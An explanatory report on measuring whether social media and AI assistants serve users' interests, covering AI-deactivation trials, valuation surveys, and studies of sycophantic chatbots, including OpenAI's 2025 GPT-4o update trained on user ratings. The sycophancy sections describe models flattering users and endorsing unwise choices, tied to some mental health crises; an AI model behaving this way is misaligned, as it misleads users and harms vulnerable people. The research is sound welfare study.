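Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to infer people's true interests and consider none ideal, so they recommend combining several. For social media, the most practical options are surveys after a delay, prices asked after a break, limits users set for themselves, and randomized breaks.

A survey the next morning could ask users whether last night's session was worth their time. By then the temptation has passed and they know how they slept. Some platforms already ask about the previous visit at the start of the next one, but this leaves out everyone who never came back. "Worth your time" also sets such a low standard that most people answer 4 or 5 out of 5. Broader questions about well-being rarely detect the effects of ranking changes, which are usually below 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05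 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group. Even a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after a major change to the news feed in 2018.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the time people wanted to spend with the time they actually spent. A large gap is a sign of moreish content, meaning content that leaves people wanting more. But the gap is a poor target, because a company could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

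After a break from a platform, people know what they would be giving up when they name a price for staying off it. But that price still includes what they would lose by being left out, and it covers the whole product, so a company can't use it to tell whether autoplay makes the product better or worse. Asking people what they would charge to read more posts of a particular kind, as in the toxicity survey, solves that problem but covers only a small part of what they do on a platform.

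Limits that people set for themselves show what they want when they plan ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if more users start adding breaks to their feeds while a company is increasing engagement, the extra engagement is probably making the product worse for them. This measure is weak because few people change their settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35 percent left it on when the company switched it on for them. The share of users with limits therefore depends heavily on the default, and people who haven't noticed a problem will not set limits. Comparing this share between versions with equally visible controls would be more informative than measuring it for a single product.

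Of these methods, only randomized breaks can detect harm people have not noticed, because the researchers make the comparison for them. But they are expensive and share the limits of the deactivation experiments, including relying on volunteers and having users switch to similar apps. A break from a whole product also cannot show which of two versions is better. To test that, a company could randomly assign users to a version for several months, give everyone a break, and then let them choose in advance which version to use for the following month.

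## What happened when people were paid to stop using AI assistants?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. These users became 0.10 SD less lonely than people who stopped for one day, and they saw more people in person. Their mood did not detectably change.

Earlier research on chatbots and loneliness mostly focused on people who use them for company or emotional support, which is a small share of chatbot use. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, while practical advice, information and writing made up about three-quarters. Dora Zhao, the Stanford University doctoral student who led the experiment, said the effect of such "more mundane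 tasks" on well-being was still unsettled, according to Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026). Using an assistant for chores may leave people more time to see friends, but it may also give them fewer reasons to call friends.

### Two weeks without an assistant

The team recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and browse mainly in Chrome. They also had to be willing to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week.

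Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days in return for $80, and a control group of 319 to stop for one day in return for $5.71. As in the Facebook experiments, the control group's short break made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT history, which includes messages sent from a phone. The histories covered only ChatGPT, so the researchers had to take people's word that they were not using other AI apps on their phones, such as Gemini.

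Participants answered a survey before the two-week break, four during it, and a follow-up two weeks after it ended. They also filled in 11 short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact. Eighty-four percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

### Less lonely, but not detectably happier

The table compares the two-week group with the control group over the two weeks.

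| Outcome | Difference in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The paper's abstract lists more time spent socializing among the significant effects, but only the trend was significant. The gap between the groups grew from day to day, while the average difference over the two weeks could be due to chance.

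People who stopped using AI worked about as many hours as the control group. The researchers did not measure how much work people got done, how well they did it, or whether they made better or worse decisions without AI. These are the main areas where someone would expect to lose out by giving up a productivity tool, so the researchers tested for the benefits of stopping more thoroughly than for the drawbacks.

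Mood and general well-being did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect similar to that of leaving Facebook. Two weeks after the break, the people who had been away were in a better mood by an estimated 0.08 SD. The p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero and the gains of 0.06 and 0.09 SD from leaving Facebook.

### Asking people instead of ChatGPT

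Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small exchanges with other people. For example, someone who wants to know how to rescue a curdled sauce can ask an assistant or phone her sister. The assistant is quicker and always available, but the phone call might turn into a conversation about the children. If she asks the assistant, she may not notice that she missed out on company, because she was only looking for help with the sauce.

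Some participants described this kind of exchange, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7 percent of the replies about social life mentioned asking people for something the participant would otherwise have asked AI for. That is about 20 people, if everyone in the two-week group who finished the study replied. More replies (18.8 percent) described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2 percent mentioned free time or fewer distractions. Overall, 42 percent described a better social life, 42 percent noticed little or no change, and 9 percent described a worse or mixed social life.

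The researchers also found that changes in social life after one week statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because they randomized access to AI but not socializing. People who already felt less lonely may have gone out more.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used AI for more minutes a day. If the harm came simply from time spent with AI, heavier users should have gained more from stopping. The researchers suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so stopping changes more for long-time users. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in their jobs or friendships, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

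### How secure is the result?

The largest weakness is uneven dropout. In the two-week group, 14 percent missed the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the control group. Control participants probably had less reason to stay because their bonus was only $5.71. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, less than 2 percent of either group was missing.

The comparison would be misleading if the extra people missing from the control group had been doing unusually well. To explain away the whole effect, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed:

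(0.117 ÷ 0.859) × 0.73 ≈ 0.10

Here 0.117 is the gap in response rates and 0.859 is the response rate of the two-week group. A difference of 0.7 SD is unlikely, but 0.1 SD would be enough to push the p-value above 0.05. To account for missing answers, the researchers' statistical model relies on an assumption nobody can check, that dropout depends only on things they had recorded.

They also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare the first survey with the last. Their main analysis used all five surveys and adjusted for demographic traits. When they compared only the first and last surveys, giving extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, the estimates were similar in size and direction. This makes it less likely that the new method created the effect, though a similar estimate based on fewer surveys could fail to reach significance.

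The team did not correct the p-value for loneliness for multiple tests, because they had registered loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses. A simple correction for testing two hypotheses would raise it from 0.028 to 0.056. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The team had planned for a sample that could detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than planned, but it still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would overstate its size.

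Imperfect compliance, by contrast, would make the average effect smaller than the effect among people who stopped. About 81 percent of those who finished the two-week break complied fully. If the others gained nothing, the average reduction in loneliness of 0.099 SD would mean a reduction of about 0.099 ÷ 0.81 = 0.12 SD among those who complied fully.

Participants knew how long their break was, and some may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. If many had done so, they would probably have reported a better mood too. OpenAI helped pay participants but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and the result does not favor its product, ChatGPT.

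There was probably some reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect could be trivial.

### After access returned

In a follow-up survey of 442 people two weeks after the break, those who had gone two weeks without AI were 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group, with an uncertainty range of about 0.03 to 0.30. This suggests that some of the benefit remained, but it is not evidence that the benefit had grown since the break.

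They also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous, meaning freer to act as they chose. Both differences were 0.18 SD, and neither had been significant at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects take time to develop. People may also have felt more competent because they had completed a two-week challenge and earned $80 for it.

People who had been away for two weeks reported that they now spent less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 SD. ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them do not confirm this. People in the two-week group spent 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the two weeks of follow-up than over the two weeks before the experiment, or about 5 fewer minutes a day, but the difference between the groups was far from significant (p = 0.80). Some people may have cut back on other assistants, which the records don't cover, or overestimated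 how much they had changed.

### How the results compare with leaving Facebook

| | Facebook, 2018 | AI assistants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,661 | 625 |
| Length of break | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Payment | $102 | $80 |
| Mood and well-being | 0.09 SD better | No significant change |
| Loneliness | 0.03 SD lower, not significant | 0.10 SD lower |
| Social contact | Index up 0.05 SD, not significant | In-person interactions up 0.18 SD |
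| Later use, self-reported | Lower | Lower |
| Later use, logged | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Asking price after the break | 14 percent lower | Not measured |

The two experiments seem to show opposite patterns, with Facebook affecting mood and AI affecting loneliness. A plausible reason is that people who leave Facebook lose a way of reaching their friends, which could cancel out the benefit of seeing more of them in person. Stopping the use of ChatGPT for work doesn't cut off contact with anyone.

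But this contrast could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error for the two loneliness estimates overlap widely. The Facebook figures also cover only people who stayed off Facebook, while the AI figures include everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the instructions. To find out whether AI or Facebook isolates people more, researchers would need to assign people who use both to give up one or the other.

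### What people lose at work

A small study from South Korea suggests some drawbacks of going without AI that Zhao's team did not measure. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users to avoid AI for four working days and keep a diary. The analysis covers 10 people, mostly students, with no control group, so it can show what such a break is like but not how common each experience is.

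Participants underestimated how long their work would take without AI. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Others accepted lower standards, and one graduate student decided that her emails to her professor did not need perfect English. Some postponed tasks until the study was over. If many of Zhao's participants did the same, they would have built up a backlog even though their working hours did not change, and they would have had to make up some of the time they spent with friends by working more the following month.

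The diaries also support the idea that AI replaces conversations. Participants had avoided asking other people for help because they feared being a burden. When the break led them to ask, two found human help more useful than AI. Several felt that work done without AI was more their own and that they understood it better.

Someone who stops using AI assistants while others continue may fall behind them. One participant said of using AI, "you're the only one losing out if you don't". This resembles the non-user externality of social media, except that the harm comes from competition at work or university rather than from missed invitations.

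*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. A short break may therefore make life without AI look harder than it would be after a few months of practice.

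### What happened when people talked to AI more

A French experiment had people use AI assistants instead of giving them up. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked randomly chosen adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

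They also found their conversations pleasant, on average more so than the control group found theirs, according to Fortune (2026). An assistant could therefore receive good ratings after each conversation while its users became worse off over the month. The team's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) had allowed for this kind of gap, noting that people might come to want more money to give up AI even if their well-being did not improve.

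The French trial was designed to start with 10,000 people, many more than the American one, and to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. But it tested personal conversations, which are rare in ordinary use, and participants had them because researchers told them to. Thinking about one's worries every day for a month might make anyone feel worse, even without a chatbot. A control group that wrote a daily diary would have shown how much of the harm came from the AI. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Fortune that AI conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, making people less inclined to go out.

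Together, the two trials suggest that people become less lonely when they stop using AI and lonelier when they use it more for personal matters. They tested different kinds of use, so neither replicates the other.

### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

Surveys suggest that AI assistants are worth a great deal to some users and little to most. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person considered one randomly chosen amount. From the answers, the researchers estimated that half of users would stop for about $11. But 12 percent refused even $500, and high valuations like these raised the mean to $124.50. The implied consumer surplus is:

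$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion for July 2025 by the same method. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came from new users.

These offers were hypothetical, and the sample may include too many enthusiasts. About a quarter of the respondents said they had a paid subscription. Since 56 percent of American adults use generative AI, that would imply that about 14 percent of all adults have one. But Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined the card payments of 174 million consumers and found that only about 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Employer-paid subscriptions may explain some of the gap. If the rest is due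 to unusually keen respondents, the $172 billion estimate is too high. But the researchers also capped each person's price at $500, which biases the estimate downward.

People may also ask for more money when an offer is real than when it is hypothetical. Zhao's team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 (37 percent) were willing to stop for $40 a week. The survey's mean and median imply that roughly three-quarters of AI users would accept that rate. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because some of the people Zhao's team screened may have objected to the monitoring or the many surveys.

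Brynjolfsson (2025) gives a median price of $37.76 a month for Facebook in 2016–17, more than three times the median for AI, from a study that held some participants to their answers. Dana's price for ChatGPT would not include compensation for losing touch with friends, so it should be a better guide to what the product itself does for her, though it may still reflect a fear of falling behind at work.

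Retention can also mislead when measured by subscriptions. Egan and colleagues found that major AI providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year, less than many other subscription services. But a provider can lose satisfied customers to a slightly better rival, because people care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. Switching also rises when companies release new models. Low retention therefore does not mean that most customers find AI useless.

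The prices are consistent with the finding on loneliness. Dana could reasonably want $40 a week to give up a tool that saves her hours of paperwork, even if she knew that it left her slightly lonelier. But she may not know that it does. After two weeks without AI, 42 percent of replies described little or no change in people's social lives, so many users might not connect AI use with loneliness even after a break. Zhao's team did not ask participants to name a new price at the end, which would have shown whether the experience changed what AI was worth to them.

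## Do people keep returning to AI assistants that flatter them?

AI assistants often tell people they are right. Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models endorse users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents do on questions about personal problems. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it affirms users' views and choices whether or not they are warranted. People who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and more eager to keep using the model.

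They expressed that wish after a short conversation. Over weeks or months, users might tire of the praise or notice that the advice was bad, and a company would then lose users by flattering them. Two randomized trials, lasting three and four weeks, tested how people's opinions of flattering models change with use. There is less evidence on whether people come back, and much of it comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

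### The version that users came back to

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and A/B tested several versions on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that according to four employees, users preferred one version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

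The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought a new version prolonged conversations and praised users too much, but OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained that it called them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

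OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a set of reward signals scores a model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The checks before release did not reveal the problem.

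| Check | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test, including ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not yet part of the launch process |

OpenAI followed the A/B test rather than its experts, and later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But if the employees are right, users had also returned more often to the flattering version, and a return visit is already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper says how large the difference in return rates was or how long the test ran.

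A Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, reposted by Low (2025), describes a similar effect. It says that relying on user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to another passage in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted by ziyunli, early versions trained heavily on users' preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This suggests that people were coming back for some reason other than improved capability. These are unnamed insiders' recollections, without figures, but they fit the employees' account of the A/B test.

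In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company said it also looks at how regularly people return, as a sign that they find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable when someone returns to have a letter translated, but weaker when she returns to hear that her business idea is brilliant, because she may not find out for months whether it was.

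For a few users, continued use fails completely as a measure of welfare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some had been talking to it for hours every day, so judging by retention, they would be among the most satisfied users. There is no comparison group to show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway, but the cases show why an average can miss serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people.

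### Four weeks with friendlier and colder models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longer of the two trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed personal matters such as health and relationships, and the rest debated government policy.

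Each person talked to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, again chosen at random. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user.

The researchers could have produced these differences with written instructions to the model, but participants might have undone them by asking it to be more formal or more chatty. They changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps before producing each word. Using thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one formal, the team worked out a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when added at one of these steps:

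adjusted numbers = original numbers + *λ* × steering vector

The trial used *λ* values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and negative values make it colder. In tests that asked models to change style, those with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

The steering also raised the model's score on a standard test of sycophancy, from 37 percent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5. The friendlier versions in the trial were therefore probably more sycophantic, so the results cannot separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement.

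The table compares people who had the two friendlier versions with people who had the two colder ones. Participants gave all the ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Friendlier minus colder, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
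| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

People found the friendlier models more pleasant but no more helpful, and their opinion of how helpful the models were hardly changed during the month. Their enjoyment did change. In the first session the friendlier models were 11 points ahead on how engaging they were. With each session this rating fell by 0.17 points for the friendlier models and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones, so the lead shrank by 0.36 points:

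lead in session 20 = 11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4 points

If the trend had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 32 sessions, or a little over six weeks, but nobody has tested whether it would.

Four weeks with a friendlier model did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Emotional health, an index based mainly on depression, anxiety and general well-being, differed by 0.00 SD between users of the friendlier and colder models, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. This rules out a benefit as large as the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook in 2020. Social health, based on loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 SD better with the friendlier models, which could be due to chance. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendlier model, but this effect faded over the month.

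The topic of conversation affected emotional health more than the model's manner did. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics, yet they were 7.5 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. This pattern would make return visits a misleading measure of welfare. However, the health effect is small, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.11 SD.

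### Wanting something more than one likes it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker can crave a cigarette that he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues argue that liking and wanting begin to diverge with friendlier AI models. Over the month, people came to enjoy these models less, yet each week they were sadder that the conversations were over. They also came to feel less understood, the opposite of what one would expect in a growing friendship.

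A company that collects ratings after a first conversation will greatly overestimate how much people enjoy a friendlier model. Waiting a month would correct most of that error, so OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help. But waiting may not correct the return rate in the same way. Suppose Dana opens the friendlier assistant each evening because she would miss it otherwise. She will keep coming back after the conversations have become dull, and the company will see a loyal user. As with the two versions of an app described earlier, the version she keeps using may not be the better one for her.

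The trial supports only part of this argument. The friendlier models were still 4 points ahead on engagement in the last session, so people who wanted them more also still liked them somewhat more. Sadness at parting increased with the colder models too, mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Some of the attachment may come from repeated contact with any chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked once a week to a plain chatbot built for the study, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companions.

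Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found that 23 percent wanted the model more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four groups if both measures had drifted at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier model instead of a colder one, and about one more for every 11 who also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

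The trial did not measure ordinary voluntary use, because participants were paid £12 an hour plus a bonus for each completed week. Ninety-one percent stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between versions. The closest thing to a behavioural test came afterwards, when participants could spend a little unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. The odds were twice as high as among 1,506 people in a parallel study who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Overall, people said goodbye to the friendlier and colder models about equally often. The share was highest for the moderately friendly version, but it was also relatively high for the coldest one, which is hard to explain as attachment.

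### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested flattery more directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a group that used no AI. All three versions had the same tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one set out several perspectives. The researchers ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any affirming language.

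People with an AI model had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement could do real damage in these situations, so the trial shows the effect of flattery where it matters most. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

People found the sycophantic version more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it, and were more inclined to act on its advice. These opinions largely held up over the three weeks, and the feeling of being understood grew. In the British trial, by contrast, the appeal of the friendlier models faded and people never found them more helpful. The American trial had fewer sessions, so some fading may have come later. Or people may tire of jokes and claimed feelings sooner than of being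 told they are right. If so, even a company that waited several weeks to collect ratings would favour the flattering version.

People with the sycophantic version of the AI model became less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, although they spent about as much time with others. They rated their satisfaction with real-world interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The researchers think the model raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the model as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

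The difference in satisfaction is statistically significant, but Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. They also compared satisfaction only between AI versions, so flattery may have lowered it, or three weeks of balanced advice may have raised it. The result is consistent with the trial that paid people to stop using AI, where satisfaction with social interactions rose slightly. General mood did not differ between the three versions.

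By the end, people with the sycophantic version said they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends or family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, again on a seven-point scale. These are stated intentions, and the participants were paid to keep coming back, as in the British trial.

In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The British results suggest that a pleasant manner matters most in first impressions like these.

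### How much flattery do people want?

In the same study, however, 227 of the 500 people (45 percent) preferred a version that did not flatter them. Those who chose the challenging version often said its advice was the most objective. A company that made flattery the default because more people chose it would give nearly half its users something they liked less.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that flattery can put people off. In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with a stranger. They talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Afterwards they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and the researchers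 carried out some of these choices.

People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. About 65 percent chose to keep the chatbot they had, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering one. That last difference could be due to chance, and all three are tiny. But if people wanted as much flattery as they could get, the differences should have favored the more flattering chatbot.

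But the ordinary chatbot also tended to agree with people. In an average conversation, 62 percent of its arguments supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The experiment therefore shows that people don't want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have found roughly the level users like best.

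In the British trial, people were most engaged by the moderately friendly version, at a setting of 0.5, and liked the friendliest one less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about 0.3. Ibrahim's participants preferred a flattering model to one with no affirmation, and OpenAI's users objected when ChatGPT called them geniuses. If people like some flattery but not too much, return rates will discourage absurd flattery and encourage the kind that users hardly notice.

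Whether that is bad for users depends on what the mildly flattering assistant does for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot, which was mildly flattering, made answers 0.12 SD more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It also moved people away from their first inclination by 0.22 SD, although 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The chatbot apparently raised enough points that people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. The more flattering version did not have this moderating effect. People slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, which in this case was also the better adviser.

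Most of these decisions had little to do with self-image, and the chatbot's replies were only about two sentences long. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where identity or ego is involved. A person who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother has more reason to enjoy agreement than a person forecasting the stock market, and she will not learn the correct answer at the end of the task.

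### Who was still there months later?

Companies know how many users return to each version of their assistants but rarely publish it, so outsiders have to rely on surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 (75 percent) were still using it, but people who had lost interest may also have ignored the second survey. If everyone who didn't reply had stopped, the retention rate would be 28 percent.

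People who used the platform more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Once the researchers accounted for intensity, people who used it for companionship or confided in it were no more likely than others to still be using it. This is weak evidence against the idea that emotional attachment in particular keeps people coming back.

After a year, the people most involved with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being than others, even after adjustment for their initial well-being, and they spent less time with other people in person. The researchers measured involvement, social contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Having friends move away, for example, could by itself lead someone to use Character.AI more and feel worse. The study also did not compare more and less flattering characters. It does show that people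 can use such a product for a year without being visibly better off than those who use it less.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they otherwise did. This finding concerns the length of conversations rather than whether people came back, and the people who expressed romantic interest may already have been absorbed in the conversation.

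The history of GPT-4o is the closest thing to a test of whether people stay with a flattering assistant when they can leave. After the April withdrawal, ChatGPT went back to the March version, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. It remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. After these protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

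Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. ChatGPT then missed a target of one billion weekly users, and subscriber churn was still a problem the following April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Less flattery may have contributed, but OpenAI also faced stronger competitors.

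When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, users protested again. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). This low share could mean that almost everyone had left the flattering model for a better one, and that the protesters were a tiny minority.

The 0.1 percent figure understates the demand. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 had that option, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose. They also had to pick GPT-4o over the default, and most people leave defaults alone. Users who moved to the newer models could still have a friendly assistant, because OpenAI had used the complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer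 and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. To learn whether flattery itself keeps people, OpenAI would have had to leave a random group of users on GPT-4o for several months, move the others to GPT-5, and compare how many in each group came back and how they were doing.

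## Does continued use weed out AI help that does not work?

An optimistic argument about retention is that people can often tell whether an AI assistant's help worked. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out in seconds, unlike someone who asks for advice about a family quarrel, and much of the work people give AI assistants is closer to the formula. Users who keep losing afternoons to code that crashes, or money to bad tax advice, will stop using the assistant, and those who pay can try a rival. A thumbs-up seconds after an answer records how the answer looked, whereas coming back next month also reflects how it worked out. Poor work should therefore lower retention, even if some flattery raises it.

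Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to rate AI help well than to use it again. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students liked a worked example with an AI chat function when researchers assigned it to them, but few picked it when they could choose their own materials, possibly because the ordinary worked example showed the complete solution straight away. If so, the students chose the option that took less effort, which may not be the one that taught them more.

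### How soon do failures show?

| What the user wants | When a failure shows | Does it point to the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| A formula or program that runs | Within minutes | Yes, it crashes or gives a wrong result |
| To finish work faster | Only in a comparison with working unaided | No, she sees only how long the job took with AI |
| To pass an exam | Weeks later | Partly, but a bad mark has many possible causes |
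| To stay good at her job | Months or years later, when she works without AI | Rarely |
| To make the right personal decision | Perhaps never | Rarely |

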